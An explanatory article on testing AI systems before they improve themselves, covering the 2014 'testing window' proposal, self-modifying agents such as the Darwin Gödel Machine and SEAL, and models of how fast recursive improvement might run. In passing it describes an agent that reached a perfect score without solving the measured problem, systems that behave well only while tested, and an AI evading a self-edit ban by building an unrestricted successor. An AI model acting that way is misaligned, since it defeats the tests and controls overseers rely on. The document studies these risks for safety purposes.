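# Safety testing of AI systems before they can modify their own code

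## The proposal and the ideas behind it

AI safety testing means examining an AI system, usually before release, for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. Companies that build AI systems run such tests on each new model. One proposal in AI safety would give testing a larger role. It starts from the possibility that AI systems will one day do the work of improving AI systems, and do it too fast for people to follow. Before that happens, there may be a period, called the testing window, when AI systems are capable enough for tests to be informative but do not yet drive their own rapid improvement. Developers could use this period to run experiments on such systems under tight restrictions, and could also set the systems to work on safety problems.

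### How developers make, change and test an AI system

A present AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Its responses depend on its weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. Engineers write training code that shows the model vast quantities of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers then train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers or by rewarding it for solving programming problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques from this later stage, in which it includes letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer.

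The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. To let the model act as well as answer, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it. An engineer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon and read every line of it. Retraining costs much more and changes the weights, and nobody can tell by reading the new weights what the model will do. Changes to the training code affect future models but not the existing one.

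Alignment is the match between how an AI system behaves and what people intend and value. Alignment research is the work of producing that match and checking that it holds. A model's aims are not written in readable form in its weights, so much of the checking consists of tests. A capability test measures what a system can do, for example by setting it a hundred programming problems and counting the correct solutions. A disposition test examines what the system chooses to do when it could do otherwise. The tester sets a task that the system can finish honestly or by a forbidden shortcut, and records which it takes. One kind of test cannot replace the other, because a model able to write a damaging program may reliably refuse to, and a model that has never done anything alarming may lack the skill. Developers need capability tests to find out whether the testing window is still open, while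 the hope of learning to trust stronger systems rests mostly on disposition tests.

### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The fear that time for testing will run out comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a human baby, then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. He thought an explosive development in science would follow, and guessed 1978 as the date.

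Later writers mostly quote the version Good (1965) gave three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on an unstated repetition, in which the first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at creating the next.

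Good thought it fairly probable that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, which left little room for a pause between the two. He added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The classic statement of the intelligence explosion therefore already included the idea of getting safety advice from the machine itself.

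His "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a series of economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to show that the explosion need not happen even if machines can do all the research. Suppose a new system doubles the research effort, but the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much effort to find. Progress then slows. It can also stall for lack of something that intelligence alone can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. In their basic model, progress accelerates if a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%, with human labour and computing power held constant. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and keep "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities, in the mathematics, go to infinity in finite time.

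Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system produces a better system, which produces a better one in turn. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term from 2001 onwards and plausibly with coining it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky used the term to mean self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve. This would include getting better at designing training runs but not getting better at chess.

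*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computers. The word "self" misleads people into picturing one program that edits its own source code.

People disagree much more about how large the human share may be before the term stops applying. Ord uses it even where humans still do almost all the work. Some AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist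 Vincent Conitzer describes the same problem arising in a working group that was asked to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI. He observes that if a process counts even when humans still take some of the steps, RSI seems to be happening already.

Whether there is any testing window depends on the definition chosen. The widest definition implies that the window closed years ago, before there was much worth testing, while the narrowest keeps it open until no human researchers are involved, however fast progress is by then. Neither is much use for planning experiments. Rapid improvement would leave people too little time to test, so the window ends when AI systems drive such improvement, even if some humans are still involved. A rising share of AI in the work is not enough to show that this is happening, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions, because the gains from one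 cycle have to feed the next.

### The proposal of 2014

In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, published *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. The post opens in an imagined 2040, when American and European funding agencies announce a joint programme to build a superhuman intelligence within three years. Methods for proving such a system safe exist only in outline and would take too long, so the programme relies on conventional computer security. The contributor thought technology or politics might well force this situation, and asked what people could still do in it.

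He begins his answer with three requirements for explosive self-improvement. The system must be able to modify its own code, have time, data and hardware, and be intelligent enough to find changes that make it better, in particular better at making further changes.

Developers can withhold code and resources from the system and run it in a sandbox, a sealed software environment that it cannot alter. They can also limit its hardware, require human approval for all incoming data, and restrict its contact with people to tests fixed in advance. The post adds an alarm that monitors the source code and freezes all computation if too much changes too quickly.

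Intelligence is different because it is what the project is trying to produce. Drawing on how engineering usually goes, the contributor argued that breakthroughs of this kind seldom happen by accident, and that first prototypes are slow, fragile and poor compared with later versions. He said the first AGI would be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity". The Chicago Pile, in December 1942, was the first reactor to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, at very low power; Trinity, in July 1945, was the first test of an atomic bomb. He also expected a large project to be safer than a small one, since a machine that took thousands of experts and enormous hardware to build would have to outdo all of that before it could improve itself explosively. A commenter compared this to a hive of alien bees that finally manages to build one artificial bee, which is no match for the hive.

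The nuclear comparison gives an interval of about two and a half years, but it makes the proposal look stronger than it is. A reactor cannot explode like a bomb mainly because it lacks the parts, as one commenter noted, and no amount of tinkering would have turned the Chicago Pile into the Trinity bomb. By contrast, a weak AI model and a strong one can share most of their design and differ in scale and training. The same thread contains a better analogy. If pieces of plutonium that already emit many neutrons are pushed together, the power climbs very high before the reaction can sustain itself. Similarly, people and software working together would greatly speed up AI research before AI could carry it on alone. This favours a gradual approach, but it also means that the window has no clear boundary.

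The contributor wanted the years in between to be used for experiments. These would place systems in controlled situations designed to bring out any malevolent behaviour, test how well people can read a system's reasoning, and measure how badly self-modification damages the constraints developers have imposed. Bieger et al. (2015) came to a similar view from Alan Turing's idea of a "child AI" that starts with little knowledge and learns from a well-chosen environment. They expected that studying concrete designs in operation would help both safety research and capability research.

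That double benefit is awkward because, as the 2014 post describes it, people would also use the interval to work out how to build a system strong enough for explosive self-improvement. Some of the work done during the interval would therefore help to end it.

One reader objected that an experiment needs theoretical backing before anyone runs it, and gave the example of physicists calculating that a nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere before they ran one. Another replied that the physicists already had working designs and data from smaller experiments when they did the calculation. The reply seems right, but it supports only a series of experiments in which each gives grounds for thinking the next one safe. That is a stricter plan than building a prototype and seeing what it does.

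### Five premises

The case for using the window rests on five separate claims:

1. The interval exists and lasts long enough for people to run experiments and act on the results.
2. Developers can tell when they are in it.
3. Tests on the systems of that period are informative.
4. The results carry over to later, more capable systems.
5. Developers will stop to test.

It needs all five, because a ten-year window is of little use to a company that cannot recognise it, or that recognises it and continues anyway.

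In 2014, readers of *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* criticized every one of these ideas. One argued that the only practical route to human-level AI might be a system that starts below human level and improves itself, passing the interesting stage before anyone could intervene. So far, people have instead trained one generation of models after another, and those models have not rewritten their own weights while in use. A related worry remains about how fast development will move once AI systems do most of the research.

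The same critic doubted that anyone could build an alarm that goes off at a chosen level of intelligence. The critic argued that developers would make no progress if they froze the system often enough to be sure of catching the transition, and would miss it if they checked only rarely.

Another objection was that a system aware of being tested has a reason to behave well until it is out of the test. Defenders of the proposal answered that a weak system would not understand people well enough to fake good behavior convincingly. That answer is less persuasive now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reliable safety testing before release became harder over the preceding year.

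A commenter pointed out that if self-modification is an inherent part of how a program works, freezing it for study produces a different program, and the next experiment has to start over. Results should carry over best to later systems when each is only slightly stronger than the one before. Ord fears that recursive self-improvement would make the jumps between releases bigger, leaving society no moderately powerful systems to learn from.

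In the last exchange, one reader wrote that armies have enemies and companies have rivals, so researchers who plan to go slowly will not get their way. The contributor cited the Space Race, in which the American side valued safety fairly highly despite great pressure, but he conceded that a project might be too urgent to wait for the best available security.

### Putting the systems to work on safety

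The second half of the proposal is to use the systems as well as study them. The 2014 post briefly suggests that early AIs could do economically valuable tasks and help test theories of how to make AI friendly. This idea has since grown into its own programme, automated alignment research, in which AI systems do research on making AI systems safe. If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, human safety researchers working at their old pace will fall behind, but the same systems might let them keep up. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes this argument in the statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

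Conitzer thinks it is a good idea for capable AI to help with alignment research, but that fully automating the research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand all remaining alignment research to an AI system, building that system is the last alignment work they do, and he doubts they could do it well without better understanding what might go wrong. His objection connects the two halves of the proposal, because someone has to test the automated researcher before relying on its reports about other systems.

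The 2014 post did not predict that developers would so soon give AI systems what it advised them to withhold. AI systems, under human direction and with access to large amounts of computing power, now write much of the code used to build their successors. One commenter came closer, predicting that programs able to write software and do research would arrive well before general AI, which would then be only "a small final step".

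## What counts as an AI modifying its own code

The 2014 proposal treats the ability to modify its own code as a single requirement for explosive self-improvement. In current AI systems, this includes at least four abilities: editing the scaffold, changing the weights, improving the algorithms and low-level code that developers use in training, and building a successor. Definitions of recursive self-improvement often don't distinguish between them. For example, the definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers a system that improves its "own architecture, training process, or underlying code". The abilities are arriving at different times. By mid-2025, researchers had working examples of all of them except building a successor, although some were very small.

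Modification is also different from improvement, since a program can rewrite itself without getting better. A program can also get much better without changing how it improves. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves became stronger than any human, while their learning algorithms stayed as people had designed them. Recursive self-improvement requires more than either modification or improvement, because the gains from one round have to help with the next.

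### Editing the scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal better. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a version became feasible only with powerful language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built one that tests changes instead of proving that they will help. They argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. For example, an extra tool may look useful but confuse the model that uses it.

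Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a simple scaffold around it. The scaffold has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each of 80 rounds then goes like this:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
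3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it has shown that it can still edit code.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the software discards it.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. These gains came from mundane changes that let later agents view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace one passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before another model chose the best.

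The improvement seems to have been recursive, since the better agents also seem to have been better at producing further agents. The best evidence is a comparison run in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. That run improved at first but soon levelled off. The gains were also fairly general. A newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

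The weights never changed, however, and they limit what any scaffold can achieve. Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models do well enough with simpler scaffolds on current benchmarks, so some of what the search found may become less useful each year. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. People wrote the rules for the archive and choosing parents, confined the agents to a sandbox and monitored the changes, but nobody had to approve a change before the next round could build on it. In a side experiment with a different objective, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify bad behaviour over successive generations.

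*Hyperagents* is the direct successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure turned each agent's logs into an instruction about what to change. The new design puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and the agent may edit all of it. This made no visible difference in programming, where the Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain close to that of the older system.

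The change helped more in other fields, where being good at the task does not make an agent good at rewriting code. One test asked agents to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The older system's median score stayed at zero until people adapted the system by hand, which raised the score to 59%. The new system reached 71% without that help, but the difference between the two is not statistically significant. The starting score of zero also exaggerates the gain, since the first agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format. Techniques the new system developed in one field, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance, helped it produce better agents in another, which is stronger evidence of recursion. Zhang and colleagues still say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The underlying model and the tests stayed fixed throughout, as did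 the rule for selecting parent agents in the main experiments.

Other systems in this family differ in when or how the editing happens. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Its scaffold may therefore change during the task, so tests run beforehand may not apply to the final version.

### Changing the weights: SEAL

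A model can't usefully edit its weights directly, but it can write the material for its own further training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a system in which the model does this. For example, when given a new passage of text, the model writes a list of the passage's implications. It can also choose training settings, such as how fast to learn. The researchers call this output a self-edit.

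SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop trains the model on a self-edit. If θ stands for the weights and SE for the self-edit, it computes

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, an ordinary method of training on examples, and θ′ stands for the new weights. The outer loop tests the updated model on a task. In the basic version a self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the update improved performance and 0 if it did not, and the system then trains the model to produce more self-edits like the successful ones. So SEAL trains a model to write better training material for itself, which is a modest form of learning to improve.

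In one experiment, a model with about seven billion weights answered questions about passages it could no longer see. It got 32.7% right before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its own notes as well raised this to 39.7%, then to 47.0% once the outer loop had taught it to write better notes. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. The lead over GPT-4.1 is tiny, but the model had caught up after only two rounds of the outer loop. The gains shrank with further rounds rather than accelerating.

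The other experiment had a more striking result but provides weaker evidence. A small model had to solve visual puzzles by choosing how to vary the examples and how to train on them. Its self-edits succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 20% before the outer loop. But there were only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, so that is 29 successes out of 40, against 8. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training, and settings that people designed succeeded every time.

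SEAL's performance on earlier passages also declined gradually as it learned new ones. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the system had to train and test an updated model. These are serious obstacles to a model that keeps rewriting itself while in use, though neither looks permanent.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In practice, both SEAL and the follow-up let the model supply only data and settings for an update procedure that people have fixed in advance, because the range of possible edits would otherwise be too large to search and evaluate.

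*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) goes further by automating the choice of training method to make models safer. The system uses automated research to find weaknesses in a model, tries different training recipes in small experiments, and runs the promising ones at full scale. An updated model replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. If no candidate passes, the process stops. Across four models, the average success rate of a kind of attack not used in training fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive only in a bounded sense, because the model changes but the search procedure and the tests do not. The model being trained also doesn't direct its own training.

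### Improving the code used in training: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms of any kind, and some of the algorithms it finds help train the models it runs on. It does not change its own weights, and it mostly does not change its own scaffold.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to change programs repeatedly. A person first writes a working program, however crude, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and supplies an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then takes a program from a database and puts it into a prompt along with other good attempts and their scores. The language models propose changes to the code, and an evaluator runs and scores the changed program. Promising versions go back into the database for use in later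 prompts. The models were two versions of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. A fast one made many suggestions, and a stronger one made occasional better ones.

This arrangement works only where a computer can grade the result. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions in about 75% of cases and beat them in about 20%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres and a way to simplify a circuit in Google's AI chips.

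AlphaEvolve's most relevant result for the testing window is its effect on Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one routine for multiplying large grids of numbers 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used component of AI models by up to 32.5%, and it reduced the time such optimisation takes from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

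So an AI system has already improved the process that produces its own underlying model, but the feedback effect is very small. Faster training doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding faster training, and each further 1% saving requires a new improvement. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because it applies to every later attempt. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better when its underlying models improve, so better models would strengthen the feedback effect.

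The method has since spread. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a related open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips. A human programmer still supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used an automated loop to run 700 overnight experiments on training code itself, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that such attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

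### Building a successor

Writing for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

An AI system can build a successor that doesn't resemble it at all. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls it "easy" RSI when AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems, and "hard" RSI when a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. The easy kind continues what companies already do and is the more likely way for the testing window to end. It also leaves open whether the new system will have the old one's goals.

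Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement, as Cunningham (2026) reports in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. These versions roughly correspond to strong and weak recursion. Weak recursion is common in the history of technology. For example, factories use machine tools to make machine tools. Strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its own replacement, would be new.

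If AI tools under human direction make research fast enough, the time for testing can run out before the maximalist version arrives. The maximalist version could also arrive first. Cunningham cites a milestone that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls adequacy, the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going with no humans in it. An AI system at that stage could build a successor unaided, but so slowly that people had plenty of time to test it.

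### Whether there is a boundary at all

Some people think AI self-modification has already begun. Thickstun says that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its programming models, as "instrumental in creating itself". If that counts as self-modification, it is too late to test AI systems before it starts. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see today's practice as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use.

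This objection defeats any plan that relies on a single threshold for "self-modification", but it is weaker against a plan that treats each ability separately. A better file editor, a 1% saving in training time and an autonomously designed successor call for different precautions. Developers have the first two, but that is no reason to stop watching for the third.

A more serious objection is that an AI system barred from editing itself could write a new AI system that has no such restriction. Designing the system so that none of its available actions changes its own code doesn't help much if it can put code on another computer. The objection seems right for scaffolds, because an agent that can write and run programs and send requests to a model can build another agent around that model.

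Weights are harder to replace because training a strong model takes a great deal of computing power, which is why Zhang and colleagues left training out of the Darwin Gödel Machine. A developer who controls the hardware can still refuse to run the training, no matter who wrote the code. A sensible restriction would therefore cover all the changes an AI system can bring about, including changes to files not normally considered part of the system.

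That makes the word "itself" less important than three practical questions: who proposes a change, who judges it, and who approves it.

| System | Who proposes a change | Who judges it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent, through a fixed procedure | Programming tests that people chose | An automatic rule; people monitor |
| Hyperagents | The agent, through a procedure it can edit | Tests that people chose | An automatic rule; people oversee |
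| SEAL | The model | Questions or puzzles with known answers | No one; the software applies the update |
| ReSI | An automated research process | Fixed tests of safety and ability | An automatic gate that people designed |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models | An evaluation function that a person supplies | The software within the search; engineers for the chip circuit |

AI systems already propose most of the changes. People have kept more control over how those changes are judged, because they choose the tests before a run begins, but several of these projects are moving toward having AI do some of the judging too. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as the simplicity of a program. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future SEAL could write its own test questions, so it would no longer need material with ready-made answers. The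 model would then also influence the standard the software uses to evaluate its updates.

People no longer approve most changes during experiments, but they still approve results before they enter real use. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Google's chip designers checked AlphaEvolve's circuit before it went into a planned chip. They could check it because the new circuit had to give the same results as the old one. New weights can't be checked this way, so a person who approves them has to rely on tests, and the approval is only as reliable as those tests.

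Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could include a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This part resembles the alarm in the 2014 proposal but has the advantage that it could respond to what a change does, rather than to how much code has changed. Someone would still have to specify which changes are bad.

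## How long the testing window could last

The testing window opens when AI systems are capable enough that people can learn something about later, stronger systems by testing them. An experiment on whether a system respects its restrictions while rewriting its own code is pointless if the system can't write working code. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can, so the window for that experiment is already open. Other experiments may have to wait for more capable systems.

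In practice, the window closes when important changes come faster than people can test them and act on the results. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test a new model and fix the problems found. It has time to do this if it produces a new model every four months, but not if it produces one every four weeks. Faster tests would lengthen the window, as would holding each model back until testing ends. Only important changes count here, because a scaffold can change in seconds without much consequence, while new weights may bring abilities that nobody has seen before.

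The length of the window depends on how soon AI systems do most of the research and how fast progress goes once they do. Most of the mathematical work is about the speed of progress.

### A simple model of the feedback

Software efficiency, S, is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. If AI systems do all the research, every doubling of S also doubles the research workforce, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The faster the easy discoveries run out, the lower r is.

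The simplest model makes the growth rate of S proportional to S^(r − 1). Ord describes this power law as the usual choice among economists. Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(r − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of the fifth doubling | Five doublings, simple rule | Five doublings, stricter rule |
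|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 months | 32 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 2.3 months | 15 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 1 week | 8 months | 11 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. Progress slows if r is below 1, stays steady if r is 1, and speeds up if r is above 1.

The last column follows the definition of r more closely. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The effect of r is smaller under this formula, but doublings still speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

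If each doubling brings one new model and a round of tests takes six weeks, then under the simple rule the testing window closes after six months at r = 2, because the third doubling takes only one month. At r = 1.2, the window stays open for nearly 21 months, by which time software is 256 times as efficient. At r = 1 or below, new models never arrive faster than they can be tested.

The starting speed matters as much as r. If the first doubling takes one month instead of four, five doublings take about eight months at r = 0.7, the same as at r = 2 with a four-month first doubling. So a process that is bound to fizzle out can still make a lot of progress in a year. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling each year, or doubling about every seven and a half months. A four-month doubling is nearly twice as fast.

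### What the model leaves out

When r is above 1, the simple rule implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is eight months at r = 2 and 31 months at r = 1.2. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers who use such equations mostly expect them to hold for a while and then fail.

Ord attributes the failure to the time that each trip round the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. A successor can't contribute until an AI system has designed it and someone has trained it. A better scaffold may take seconds, a better way of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord thinks each of these times has a minimum. If so, ability can't go to infinity in finite time, however much each loop adds. He considers it plausible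 that progress would speed up until the loops run as fast as machines allow, continue at that rate for a while, and then level off.

A minimum generation time would be of limited help to testers. If a training run can't take less than two months, people get a chance to test every two months. But the minimum doesn't limit how much more capable each new model is than the last, and people can learn less about the next model from testing the current one if the gap between them is large. Scaffolds could also change many times between training runs. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

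The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI systems did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go at most ten times faster. If AI systems did 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. A few tasks that only people can do would limit the speed-up, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about five weeks.

The most disputed omission is computing power. In the model, research depends only on labour, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments and train new models.

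### The case for a short window

The underlying question, which Yudkowsky posed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is what returns an AI gets when it reinvests its abilities in improving itself. More recent work tries to estimate those returns.

In response to sceptics who doubt that AI could design and build better chips quickly enough, the research group Forethought argues that AI systems might improve dramatically on existing chips, through better model designs, training methods, data and scaffolds. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, and distinguishes it from explosions that also involve advances in chip technology or the whole industrial base. Those would depend on factories and supply chains, so they would presumably leave more time for testing.

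In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the software version. Besides r, their main inputs are the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, the diminishing returns from having more researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software efficiency, which determines how long a high value of r could matter.

This reasoning gained much more prominent support in September 2026, when Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that years of AI progress could happen in months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They urge governments to act, and their proposals include a possible limit on how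 fast AI capabilities increase, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI systems, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper. Because companies can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The copies would then help build better successors. Chan and colleagues see preliminary evidence that this feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and bottlenecks from tasks that are hard to automate.

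Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese press account of the paper, reports central estimates of r of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress would take about five weeks.

The simple rule gives results of the same order. Starting from a four-month doubling, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 28 months at r = 1.2, and after about 8 months at r = 1.9. However, software has to become 100,000 times as efficient at r = 1.2, compared with only about 13 times at r = 1.9. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A tenfold speed-up with r near the bottom of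 the range therefore requires software to have enormous room left to improve.

Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* makes an earlier and bolder version of the argument. It imagines hundreds of millions of AI systems completing a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would also be a gain of at least 100,000 times. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

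These sources share some contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Tom Davidson, who helped build Forethought's model, and Daniel Eth, who has written on the subject with him, both co-wrote the September paper. A larger workforce also doesn't guarantee proportionally faster research, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. But if companies could run millions of AI researchers, they could waste most of that labour and still have far more than they have today.

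### The case for a long window

Research has usually become harder as a field matures. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress requires ever more research effort in industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. AI could be an exception because AI systems can do the research, but only if they improve faster than the problems get harder.

They would also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments and similar work. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. Better researchers might partly make up for this by wasting fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied changes in the relative prices of researchers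 and experimental computing power to estimate how far one can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive.

Training the final model may also be a bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small scales, so some new methods help mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, if the supply of computing power stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became.

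The feedback could also produce only a short burst of progress. AI helps most where a computer can check the answer with little compute, for example in making a program run faster. Suppose two processes in training a model use equal compute. If AI cut one to almost no compute but couldn't improve the other, total efficiency would nearly double and then stall. Some parts are also close to their limits. A routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

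Such a burst might not make AI systems much better at anything except AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think faster progress is more likely in the near term on narrow tasks that a program can check than across the broad range of abilities that matter in the economy. That could leave people more time to test for dangerous abilities outside those tasks. Testers can't safely assume they will have that time, because AI research itself might produce a system that learns new skills much more efficiently.

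The remaining obstacles lie outside the research. AI companies need data to train on, money for chips and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. They also describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could gradually relieve a shortage of computing power.

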